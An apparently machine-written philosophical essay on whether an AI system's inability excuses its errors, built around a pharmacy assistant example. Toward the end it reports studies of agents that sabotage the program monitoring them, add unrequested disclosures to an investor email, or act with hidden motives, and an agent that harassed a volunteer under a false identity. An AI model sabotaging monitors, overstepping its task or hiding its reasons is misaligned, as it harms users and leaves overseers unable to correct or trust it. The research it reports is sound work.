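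Write O*p* for "it ought to be the case for Adams that *p*", ◇*p* for "*p* can still come about", and [A]*p* for "Adams sees to it that *p*". An arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Three of the ten versions are then:

- Ought implies possible: O*p* → ◇*p*. The required outcome can still come about, by whatever means.
- Ought implies ability: O*p* → ◇[A]*p*. Adams has a choice that guarantees the outcome, whatever anyone else does.
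- Ought implies opportunity: O*p* → (◇*p* ∧ ◇¬*p*). The outcome is still open, so it may or may not come about.

Suppose Adams and Brown are deciding separately whether to go into a café at six. Neither can control what the other does, and the café will be open whatever they choose. The three versions differ on which duties Adams could have.

| Supposed duty of Adams | Ought implies possible | Ought implies ability | Ought implies opportunity |
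|---|---|---|---|
| To be in the café at six | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| To meet Brown there | Allowed | Ruled out, since Brown may stay away | Allowed |
| To ensure that the café is open | Allowed | Allowed, since it will be open whatever he does | Ruled out, since nothing can change it |

The oddest verdict is that Adams could have a duty to ensure that the café is open. The ability version allows this because the café will be open whatever Adams does, so every choice Adams makes guarantees it. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore discuss a stricter version that requires both ability and opportunity. They read Peter Vranas, a leading defender of the principle who considers it a conceptual truth, as holding a similar view. They also show which versions imply others. For instance, anyone who accepts that "ought" implies ability must also accept that it implies possibility.

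In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) defines inability as having no action that ensures a result whatever others do, and takes "ought implies can" to mean that this inability cancels the duty. Wang distinguishes inability from failure. If Adams and Brown both happen to go to the café, they meet, even though Adams was unable to ensure it. By the same standard, an assistant that reads 99 labels in 100 correctly might count as unable to read labels because it cannot guarantee a correct reading, and the principle would then excuse far too much.

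A still stricter version requires control, which means that Adams can guarantee either the outcome or its opposite. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* argues against also requiring that an agent be able not to do its duty. It then considers a world in which nobody can act otherwise than they do. If "ought implies can" is the only requirement, people in that world may still have duties, but only ones they fulfill. The same would be true of a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input, if "can" meant that this exact program could have given a different output. Such a program could then never violate its specification, so anyone who applies the principle to software needs a looser sense of "can".

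An agent may be able to do what it ought to do without knowing which action that is. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) gives the example of an agent betting on a hidden coin. A correct bet wins €10, while a wrong bet or no bet wins nothing. One of the available bets would win, so in the objective sense the agent ought to win and can. But it cannot knowingly win, because it cannot tell which bet that is. The paper's logic adds a subjective "ought", based on what the agent can tell apart, and ensures that an agent can knowingly do anything it subjectively ought to do. If the pharmacy assistant could not see the decimal point, it was in the same position as the bettor. It could easily have printed "2.5 mg", but not knowingly. Because a language model can print almost any short answer, an excuse based on inability will usually have to be that the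 model could not know which answer to print.

Van Berkel and Lyon also include a version of "ought implies can" on which an agent ought to be able to do whatever it ought to do. On this version, the duty survives the inability, and the inability is itself a defect. A pharmacy would take a similar view of an assistant that cannot read worn labels, although this version does not determine who has to fix the defect.

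### No violation, or a violation without blame

Suppose the pharmacy's specification tells the assistant to state the dose on the label, and the assistant misses the decimal point with nothing to indicate that it has misread the label. On the entailment reading, if "can" means "can knowingly", the rule did not bind the assistant in this case, so the assistant did not violate it. Inability would be a weaker excuse for breaking a separate rule against stating a wrong dose, because the assistant could have followed that rule by stating no dose.

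On the presupposition reading, the assistant neither complied with the rule nor violated it, so a grader would have to leave the case out of the count.

If "ought" only suggests "can" (an implicature) and does not entail it, inability does not cancel the violation. A developer that publishes a rule suggests that its system can follow it, but can cancel that suggestion by saying otherwise. OpenAI did this when it admitted that its models do not yet fully match its current Model Spec. The fair-blame principle also leaves the violation in place, but it rules out blaming the assistant if it could not have done better.

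A developer can decide what counts as violating its specification without settling the philosophical dispute, because a specification is a written standard. Teachers mark a wrong answer wrong even when the pupil never had a chance to learn the material, and the mark need not imply blame. OpenAI deliberately writes its specification ahead of what its models can do, so "a violation without blame" is the more useful verdict. If "ought" entails "can", the rules that today's models cannot yet follow would not bind them, and a pharmacy developer that excused the wrong dose on those grounds might have no record that its assistant misreads worn labels.

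## Justification, excuse and exemption, and whose excuse it is

Even if a wrong dose counts as a violation when the assistant could not read the label, its inability may reduce or remove the blame. Whether it does depends on which plea someone is making, because incapacity can support several.

### Three ways to answer for a dropped tray

"A Plea for Excuses", in Austin's *Philosophical Papers* (1961), gives the classic account of justification and excuse. On his account, only someone who offers a justification accepts full responsibility for the act. In his example, a guest who dropped a tea tray because an emotional storm was about to break out has a justification, while a guest who dropped it because of a wasp has an excuse. If a two-year-old dropped it, her parents would say that she is only two, which is an exemption rather than a justification or an excuse.

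In the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, the legal scholar George Fletcher asks first whether an act broke a rule, then whether the violation was unjustified, and last whether the person is accountable for it. A "no" at any point ends the inquiry. Killing a fly breaks no rule. Taking a neighbor's car without permission to rush a sick child to the hospital breaks a rule but is justified. An insane attacker's act is unjustified, but the attacker is not accountable for it.

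Fletcher counts insanity as an excuse, but the legal philosopher John Gardner treats it as a separate kind of plea in his paper *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*. Someone who says "I finally lost my temper" claims to have reacted in an understandable, human way, whereas someone who says "my new medicine had a strange effect on me" denies responsibility altogether.

### Which plea incapacity is

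Incapacity is hardly ever a justification, since being unable to read a label doesn't make a wrong dose right. The pharmacy assistant would have a justification if the manufacturer had misprinted the label and the assistant broke its rule by giving the correct dose. Incapacity can support any of the other three pleas, with different results.

| Plea | What it claims about the wrong dose | What follows |
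|---|---|---|
| Denial of duty | The rule did not bind the assistant on this label | There is no violation to record |
| Excuse | The assistant broke the rule, but the error does not count against it | The violation stays on record, and the next error needs an excuse of its own |
| Exemption | The assistant is not the kind of thing that can answer for errors | The violation stays on record, and any blame must fall on people, this time and every time |

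Austin warns that few excuses clear anyone completely, and that most only get people "out of the fire into the frying pan". Someone who has broken a dish may have no better defense than clumsiness, which sounds more like an accusation. Incapacity has the same drawback. Saying that the assistant can't read faint decimal points clears it of carelessness but also gives the pharmacy a reason to stop relying on it.

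### Fitness for the role

Gardner's theory in *The Gist of Excuses* explains the drawback. He argues that a valid excuse shows that the person lived up to expectations, in the sense of what others were entitled to demand of someone in that role rather than what they predicted. He imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is reaching for a gun and kills her. His excuse depends on whether he was as level-headed as a soldier in such a place should be. A recruit may face a lower standard than a sergeant, but only because a soldier's role changes with rank and training.

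The rival view is that the soldier has an excuse if he stayed as calm as he could. Gardner replies, first, that a person's capacity for courage or calm at a given moment is simply how courageous or calm the person is at that moment. "I was as calm as I could be" then means no more than "I was as calm as I usually am", and nobody accepts "I've always been a bit of a panicker" as an excuse. Second, even if capacity is something separate, the soldier should have had more of it. Gardner concludes that incapacity is "a mode of unfitness in its own right".

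Gardner says in a footnote that excuses about skill work in much the same way. His first reply doesn't apply well to skill, because a system can have a skill without using it. The pharmacy assistant could have used its enlarging tool but never did, so "it did as well as it could" would be false even if it never did better. His second reply applies easily. A system that reads labels at a pharmacy counter should be able to read the labels that pharmacies get, and proof that it can't would show that it is unsuited to the job.

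This leaves room for a different excuse. Gardner's *The Mark of Responsibility* describes people who wander onto a film set, mistake the fighting for real and injure someone in what they think is self-defense. They acted wrongly, but they had good reason for their belief. The assistant would have a similar excuse if a fully competent reader would also have seen "25" on that label and suspected nothing. Its defender would then be arguing that the assistant was good enough for the job, which is nearly the opposite of pleading incapacity. Courts have to decide how good is good enough whenever they set a standard of negligence.

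Other theorists tie excuses to control. According to Fletcher's entry *Excuse*, the retributive theory of punishment assumes that nobody is accountable for an act they could not have avoided. Manwaring (2019), in *Capacity and Culpability*, argues that if incapacities make offenders less culpable, the criminal law ought to take account of this. The two camps have similar views in one respect, because Fletcher interprets "could not have avoided" as a question of what it would be fair to expect of the person in that situation. They disagree about someone who could never have become fit for the role. Many who stress control would excuse that person, but Gardner would not, and he says that asking whether the unfitness was the person's fault misses the point.

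That is hard on people. The soldier did not choose his nerves, and blame and punishment hurt, so it seems unfair to impose them on someone who could not avoid them. This worry carries less weight when the only question is whether to keep using software at a pharmacy counter, and Gardner's account is the better guide for that decision. Gardner's account also implies that good intentions are not enough. Morton similarly argues in *Moral Incompetence* that much of the harm done by well-meaning people comes from a kind of incompetence, which can make even sincere and intelligent people deeply flawed as moral agents. An assistant with perfect intent alignment could be unfit in the same way.

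### Can anyone excuse a machine?

Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, sorts pleas by their effect on resentment. Someone who pleads "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" asks the injured person not to resent this injury, but to keep treating the other as a normal, responsible adult. Someone who pleads "he's only a child" asks the injured person to see the other differently and to suspend resentment more generally. The philosopher Gary Watson later called the first group of pleas excuses and the second exemptions. People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward someone exempt, and see a person "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

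Engineers already see language models in roughly this way. But if every AI system is exempt, it seems pointless to ask whether a particular error has an excuse.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, defends a strong version of this objection. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as non-negotiable and halt when it is about to cross one. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which a second model turns into a single score covering accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else. Sarma concludes that a model trained this way can trade any consideration for any other, and is therefore an instrument rather than a defective agent. It has no obligations to violate, just as a courtroom recording, unlike a witness, has no obligation to tell the truth.

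Sarma calls this a formal proof but draws conclusions about the finished model too quickly from how training works. The score plays no part once the model is in use, and training on a single score might still produce a firm habit of refusing to cross certain lines. Natural selection favored little besides reproduction, yet it produced people who rule out some acts entirely.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) relies less on architecture. It treats accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. Gardner's work suggests a further difficulty, because he thinks only those who can give their real reasons, without inventing any, can offer excuses. A model will readily explain its mistakes, but *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen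 and Schroeder, 2026) cites Anthropic's own warning that reasoning models "don't always say what they think".

The usual reply is that sorting the pleas still matters because it shows people what to do next. Lawyers have had similar doubts about their own categories. *Justification versus Excuse* recounts that the drafters of the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justification and excuse, and thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefits. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, agrees that the difference has proved hard to define.

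One of Gardner's reasons for keeping the categories is to protect the defendant's self-respect. In the early 1990s, campaigners in England wanted women who had killed abusive partners to be able to plead provocation, an excuse, even where diminished responsibility would have been easier to prove. Either plea would have reduced murder to manslaughter, but only provocation presented the women as people who had reacted for intelligible reasons. This concern does not apply to an AI pharmacy assistant, which has no self-respect to protect, as far as anyone knows.

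The distinction between justification and the other pleas does pass the test. A developer should train away a misreading, but if the assistant broke a rule to correct a misprinted label, the developer should keep the behavior and rewrite the rule.

The distinction between excuse and exemption is less useful. An exemption covers everything a system does, so it doesn't separate the assistant that could not see the decimal point from the one that never checked, though the two need different repairs. But engineers can diagnose and retrain either assistant without deciding whether its failure is excused or exempt. The distinction matters when the pharmacy decides whether to keep the assistant, which it has good reason to withdraw if the error shows that it is unfit, but little reason if a fit system would have made the same error. This judgment doesn't require blame, as people can call a ladder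 unfit for use without resenting it. The objection therefore succeeds against blaming the system, but it leaves a narrower kind of excuse that concerns only fitness.

Exempting the system risks leaving nobody answerable for the harm. Nguyen and colleagues borrow the term "accountability sink" for a structure that absorbs blame so that no one is held to account. They examined a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, attacked a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a software project. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person operating it. Klaassen and Schroeder see a milder form of the problem in Anthropic's constitution. In their view, presenting Claude as a good person draws attention away from the company that builds, configures and sells it.

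### Why excuses do not pass to others

Justifications usually extend to helpers. If it was right to take the neighbor's car for the sick child, it was also right for a friend to drive it. Mousourakis reports in *Justifications, Excuses and the Reasonable Person Standard in the Criminal Law* that the law generally acquits someone accused of helping with a crime if the person who carried it out was justified.

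Excuses are personal because they concern how pressure, ignorance or illness affected one person, whereas a justification concerns the act, which is equally right no matter who helps. In Fletcher's example, a bystander shouts encouragement to an attacker who turns out to be insane. The attacker is not accountable, but the bystander, who is sane, may be liable. German law makes an exception that fits this reasoning. It can excuse people who break the law to save a close relative from danger, presumably because they feel much of the same pressure as the relative.

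The distinction between justification and excuse also affects who may intervene. Fletcher argues that prison guards may stop an escape that is excusable but not one that is justified. Likewise, a pharmacist should block a wrong dose even if the assistant has a complete excuse for it, but should let through a dose that corrects a misprint.

A principal, meaning someone on whose behalf another acts, can therefore be liable even when the agent has a complete excuse. The pharmacy assistant may have been unable to see the decimal point, but its developer had to decide which labels to test and what to promise, and the chain had to decide whether to keep a pharmacist checking. The developer and the chain each need an excuse for their own decisions. The evidence may overlap, since the developer also has a better excuse if no reasonable test would have revealed the assistant's weakness.

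Fletcher adds that an excuse leaves the rule unchanged. A defendant acquitted because he didn't know the law is guilty if he then repeats the act. Similarly, a developer who has already pleaded ignorance of a particular blind spot can't do so again.

### The airline and its chatbot

In a Canadian case, an airline tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death in Ontario, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that people who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating the opposite policy. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within days, but the airline did not grant the reduced fare. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading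 words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

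Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link did not excuse the airline, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

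The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a separate agent. If nobody had ever given the chatbot the correct policy, that might excuse the chatbot, but the airline had put the chatbot on the website and would have needed its own excuse. If the chatbot instead could not answer for its actions at all, the airline was the obvious party to answer for them.

Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. He did not ask whether the chatbot could have done better, and the airline gave him no information about how it worked. By this reasoning, an airline that had tested its chatbot on fare rules and still missed the error might have had a defense based on its own conduct rather than the chatbot's limits, though his remark about responsibility for everything on the site sounds stricter.

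The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It also deals only with the company that deployed the chatbot. A patient who received the wrong dose could make a similar argument against the pharmacy chain, which could not defend itself by proving that the assistant was unable to read the label. The chain might then have its own claim against the developer, which had promised in its brochure that the assistant could do so.

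## What counts as being unable

To decide whether to excuse the pharmacy assistant, someone has to decide whether it could have complied, and people mean several things by "could". A technician may be right that the assistant can read labels, because it reads hundreds every day, and its developer may also be right that it could not read this one.

### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and ball, and an equally good player who has neither and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, meaning they have the skill, but only the first has the specific ability, because that player is in a position to serve now.

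An assistant that usually reads medicine labels well has the general ability to read them, but it lacks the specific ability to read a label correctly when the scan doesn't show the decimal point. Lacking the specific ability is enough to excuse a single wrong dose, because the assistant had no chance to use its general ability. Whether to withdraw the assistant depends more on its general ability, because one unreadable scan is little evidence of how well it will read other labels.

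Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the simple ability to do so, but an intentional ability also requires some control over the result. A pharmacy needs an assistant with the intentional ability, but one that guesses a dose of 2.5 mg and happens to be right has only the simple one.

The answer also depends on what counts as the assistant. The language model inside it may be unable to make out a faint decimal point, while the model and its enlarging tool together can. Wang shows that, in general, a group may be able to guarantee a result that no member can guarantee alone, but if the group cannot guarantee it, neither can any member. An assistant that cannot get the dose right alone may therefore be able to do so with a technician who types in the label, so proof that the assistant was unable does not show that the pharmacy was.

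### Would it succeed if it tried?

According to the conditional analysis, the best-known theory of ability, someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. For example, a bystander who stayed on the bank was able to save the swimmer if she would have reached him in time had she jumped in.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a famous counterexample to the conditional analysis. Someone offers a man a bowl of candy that includes small red sugar balls. The man has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is unable to touch one. On the conditional analysis, he is able to take one because he would succeed if he chose to, but he cannot make that choice.

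The analysis also seems to deny abilities that people have. In a standard counterexample, a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, so the analysis implies that she was unable to make the putt. Most people would say that she was able to and slipped up. Defenders can reply that the analysis concerns only specific ability and that the golfer keeps her general ability. But if everyone who tries and fails lacked the specific ability to succeed, every honest failure would come with an excuse.

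Later theories try to keep the link between ability and trying without these results. The "new dispositionalists" treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile although it won't break when struck, and a person can likewise keep an ability that something prevents them from using. But Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. On Jaster's own theory, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. This fits the golfer, who sinks most easy putts, but someone still has to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

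*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because a model may fail through random variation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answers. It describes capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items. One misread label is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can't read labels.

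### What "trying" means for a language model

A language model has no obvious moment when it decides to try. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models by replacing "trying" with something engineers can test. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each word of the reply.

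Under their test, an output directed at a task should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when only irrelevant parts do. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model following an instruction to answer 57 to everything gives the same correct answer but fails the first condition, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

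An engineer could run the same test on the pharmacy assistant by changing first the printed dose and then the color of the box. If the assistant answers 25 mg whatever dose is printed, perhaps because that is the medicine's most common strength, it isn't trying to read the label in this sense, so its wrong answer doesn't show whether it can. This sense of trying requires much less than the one in Christiano's definition of alignment, because a model can try to read a label in this sense without wanting to help the person who asked.

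Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioral tests won't settle every case. Different internal processes may produce the same outputs, and in a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. Their account also faces a problem like Lehrer's candy example. Training on human ratings seems to leave most of a model's skills in place while making it less likely to attempt certain things, such as hate speech. If such training meant that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

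### Latent skills

A model may have a skill that never shows in ordinary use, and drawing it out is called elicitation. Chen and colleagues list two kinds of evidence in the appendix where they define misalignment. Either would be enough to show that a model can do a task.

- Someone gets the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, by altering its internals directly, or by some other method that draws on skills it already has.
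- The model succeeds at a different task that it could not do without the skill in question.

The second kind can show that a claim of inability is false. Suppose the assistant misstates doses but correctly sorts scans by strength, always putting 2.5 mg before 25 mg. It must then be detecting the decimal point, unless it sorts by something else, such as the size of the box. The inference is only as reliable as the evidence that the assistant used no such shortcut.

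A model may also fail at a task because it failed at an earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes testing models that handle both images and text on a task unaided, then with correct results from the earlier steps, and then with corrupted ones. If an assistant gives the wrong dose from a scanned label but the right one once somebody types in the label's text, its defender can still argue that it couldn't read the scan, but not that it couldn't match a dose to a label.

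Light fine-tuning is the most disputed item on Chen and colleagues' list, because "far less data" has no fixed limit. A few thousand examples are a tiny fraction of a model's original training data but may still teach it something new. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin take a position in between. They regard the fine-tuned model as strictly a different model, but they count success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation required.

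Whether a model counts as unable to do something depends on how much effort goes into eliciting the ability. Almost every failure looks like incapacity if nobody makes that effort, but very few do if the effort is unlimited, since enough training can teach a model most things. A developer's claim that a model was unable to comply is therefore incomplete unless it says how hard anyone tried to elicit the ability.

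### 2%, 60% and 98%

Suppose engineers give the pharmacy assistant a batch of badly worn labels under three set-ups, starting with the one used at the counter.

| Set-up | Correct doses | Who could have arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt asking for the dose | 2% | Already in use |
| A longer prompt telling the assistant to enlarge every scan | 60% | The pharmacy chain or the developer |
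| The longer prompt, after light training on worn labels | 98% | The developer |

Chen and colleagues would say that the assistant at the counter was capable of reading worn labels, because light training brought the skill out. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the reliable skill may have been absent until the training supplied it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds instead of a yes-or-no answer. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and reliable above the upper one. With an upper threshold of 95%, only the third set-up is reliable, and the other two fall in the uncertain region between the thresholds.

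The usefulness of a 2% success rate depends on the task. In a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 87%. That is valuable in programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that works, but a technician has no way to tell which of a hundred suggested doses is right. A 2% success rate is also enough to show that a model can do something forbidden, so a developer whose model writes bomb instructions once in fifty attempts can hardly claim that it is unable to.

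The 60% accuracy figure is ambiguous. The assistant might have a 60% chance of reading any given label correctly, or it might always read the same 60% of labels correctly and misread the rest. In the first case, taking the majority answer from 101 independent readings of each label would raise accuracy to about 98% without any training. In the second, repetition wouldn't help, because the assistant was unable, with that prompt, to read the labels it got wrong.

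As installed, the assistant could almost never state the right dose for a worn label, although it might still have been able to decline. The chain could have set it up to succeed more than half the time, and the developer could have made it fairly reliable. Inability is therefore a good excuse for the assistant, a weaker one for the chain and the weakest for the developer, unless they had no reason to suspect that worn labels were a problem.

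### Being unable to bring oneself to act

Lehrer's man has working hands and candy within reach, but he cannot will himself to take it. The political philosopher David Estlund asked whether that sort of inability removes a requirement. He imagined a man named Bill who dumps his garbage by the side of the road and pleads that he is too selfish to stop. Estlund replies that Bill is able to stop. On his view, people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up, and Bill could easily dispose of his garbage properly if he tried. Being unable to bring himself to try doesn't release him, since otherwise the most selfish people would have the fewest duties. Estlund was answering those who reject demanding theories of justice because they think human nature is too selfish to meet them.

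His argument is convincing about Bill, but it relies on much the same conditional that Lehrer's example was meant to refute. We can keep both verdicts by asking what would change the person's behavior. Bill would probably stop dumping if he faced a large fine. The man with the aversion might refuse the red candy no matter what reward anyone offered him, and it would be harsh to call that a lack of effort.

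### Models that flatter or guess

Training can give a model something like Bill's selfishness. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites research suggesting that human ratings can favor agreeable answers over truthful ones in some settings. The flattering model may have learned from such ratings to praise a user's wrong sum. By Estlund's argument, the model has no excuse, because it has the skill and lacks only the tendency to use it.

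The comparison with Bill is imperfect because people imagine his selfishness and his ability to carry garbage as separate things, and picture him overcoming his selfishness by an effort of will. Training shapes a model's skills and tendencies together, through the same adjustments to the same numbers, and there may be nothing else in the model that could overrule the result. We can still ask the same question about the model that we asked about Bill. If the model gets the sum right when a stranger's name is put on it, the failure is one of propensity. If no prompt or light training ever brings out the correct answer, incapacity is the better description. Many failures will fall between these two, and how we classify them will depend on the amount of elicitation.

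Guessing often falls somewhere between being able and unable to comply. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace it to next-word training and to tests that reward only accuracy. Guessing with these causes resembles a bad habit, which a model can break only if it has an internal signal that it is guessing.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten fairly small models for a signal of which questions to decline. Just before each reply began, they measured how strongly the model favored an opening such as "The answer is" over one such as "I don't know". This preference was generally weaker when the question had no answer, so the models contained information about which questions to decline. They still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from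 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The team traced the decision to components that typically made up about 5% of each model. Those in earlier layers built up a push toward answering, and those in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. The team therefore calls this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

If that is right, a guessing model has more in common with the man and his candy than with someone who lacks information. But the finding holds only on average. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the signal would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models may have had no usable sign that they should abstain on some of the questions they wrongly answered, and those guesses would reflect real incapacity. Many of the others look correctable. When the team trained a small add-on program to read the activity of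 the same components, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by their own preference. The pharmacy assistant made this kind of correctable guess when it stated the dose despite rating its own reading as unreliable.

### Errors that had to happen

Some defenders of AI systems argue that errors are mathematically inevitable, so nobody should count them as violations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) is the best-known support for this argument. It defines a hallucination as any failure to match the correct output and proves that no computable language model can avoid hallucinating, whatever its design or training data.

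The proof uses a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Xu and colleagues define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once, and a variation on the construction makes every model wrong infinitely often.

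The theorem is a very weak excuse for any particular error. In the proof, the correct answers are defined to differ from the models' answers. Any model would get some possible set of truths wrong, but it doesn't follow that the doses printed on medicine labels are among them.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains failures in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, infinitely many questions are more than a billion characters long, and nobody will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, a developer can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that when a real model fails, the fault is in the data or the algorithm.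 Their result doesn't guarantee that any developer can obtain enough data, so it doesn't rule out the weaker excuse that avoiding the failure wasn't feasible.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a statistical argument that comes closer to real systems. Its main example is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out if it hasn't learned them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But the paper points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no such errors. OpenAI's summary for general readers, published under the same title, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, while accepting that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable.

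Imamura describes a limit on what abstention can achieve for yes-or-no questions in mathematics. No program can correctly sort all the provable statements from the refutable ones in standard theories of arithmetic. A program that may abstain can avoid every error, but only by leaving some of these statements undecided. For arithmetic with addition alone, though, a method exists that answers every question correctly. Imamura adds that the theorem provides no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. Reading a number off a label is not an undecidable problem, so the developer of the pharmacy assistant can't appeal to this limit either.

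An assistant can be almost certain to make some error without any particular error being unavoidable. If it reads each label correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 labels is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 10,000 labels, an error is practically certain. Similarly, some drivers in a city will surely run a red light this year, though each of them could have stopped. The risk of error is a good reason for the chain to keep a pharmacist checking the labels. But to excuse the wrong dose, the developer can't just appeal to probability and would have to show that the assistant could not have read that particular scan.

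## Testing whether an AI system was unable, mistaken or unwilling

To test whether the assistant could have read the blurred scan, the pharmacy developer could give it the same scan again. If the assistant never finds the decimal point, even with the image enlarged and a prompt that asks only for the number on the label, it was probably unable to read it. If it answers 2.5 mg at once, something else caused the error. It may have been mistaken about its situation, because the technician had just been asking about another medicine that does come in 25 mg tablets. Or perhaps it had a habit that its specification forbids, such as answering without checking, and would have made the same error even if it had known all the facts.

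The error looks the same in each case, but how the assistant would behave in other circumstances depends on the cause. If it was unable to get the dose right, it will improve only with a clearer image or more training. If it was mistaken, it will get the dose right as soon as someone corrects the mistake. If it was unwilling, in the loose sense that it had the skill and the facts but not the tendency to use them, it will keep making the error after the correction.

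### Changing one feature at a time

In 2026, Aditya and Gerson studied this problem in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and called such investigations "model incrimination". They imagine a coding agent putting a bug in the program that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent may only have been confused, since language models often do strange things. Investigators therefore need methods that can clear a model as well as incriminate it.

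Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to see how it interpreted its task, and list the motives that might explain what it did. They then change only one feature of the prompt or the files and run the model many more times. If the behavior becomes rarer, that feature probably contributed to it.

In one case, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi added warnings about this to the email in 65% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance material prompted the warnings.

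They then removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%. Removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it much less, by around 10 points, and removing the risk to the company barely changed it. The rate came close to zero, at about 3%, only when they removed several motives together.

Kimi's explanations would have been a poor guide to these results. It cited many motives at once, and ethics was not the most frequent. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% when it was going to a reporter and 11% when it was going to landlords. A model with purely ethical motives would have warned them all at more similar rates, so the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too.

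Aditya and Gerson warn that it is hard to know exactly what an edit to the prompt changes. Deleting the ethical passages might also make the file shorter and less alarming. Some causes have a visible effect only after stronger ones are removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other motives had been removed. Researchers also usually can't check their conclusions against the model's true motive, because nobody knows it. The best substitute is agreement between methods with different weaknesses. Aditya and Gerson think their approach can sometimes find a single decisive factor, but that it works much less well when several factors interact.

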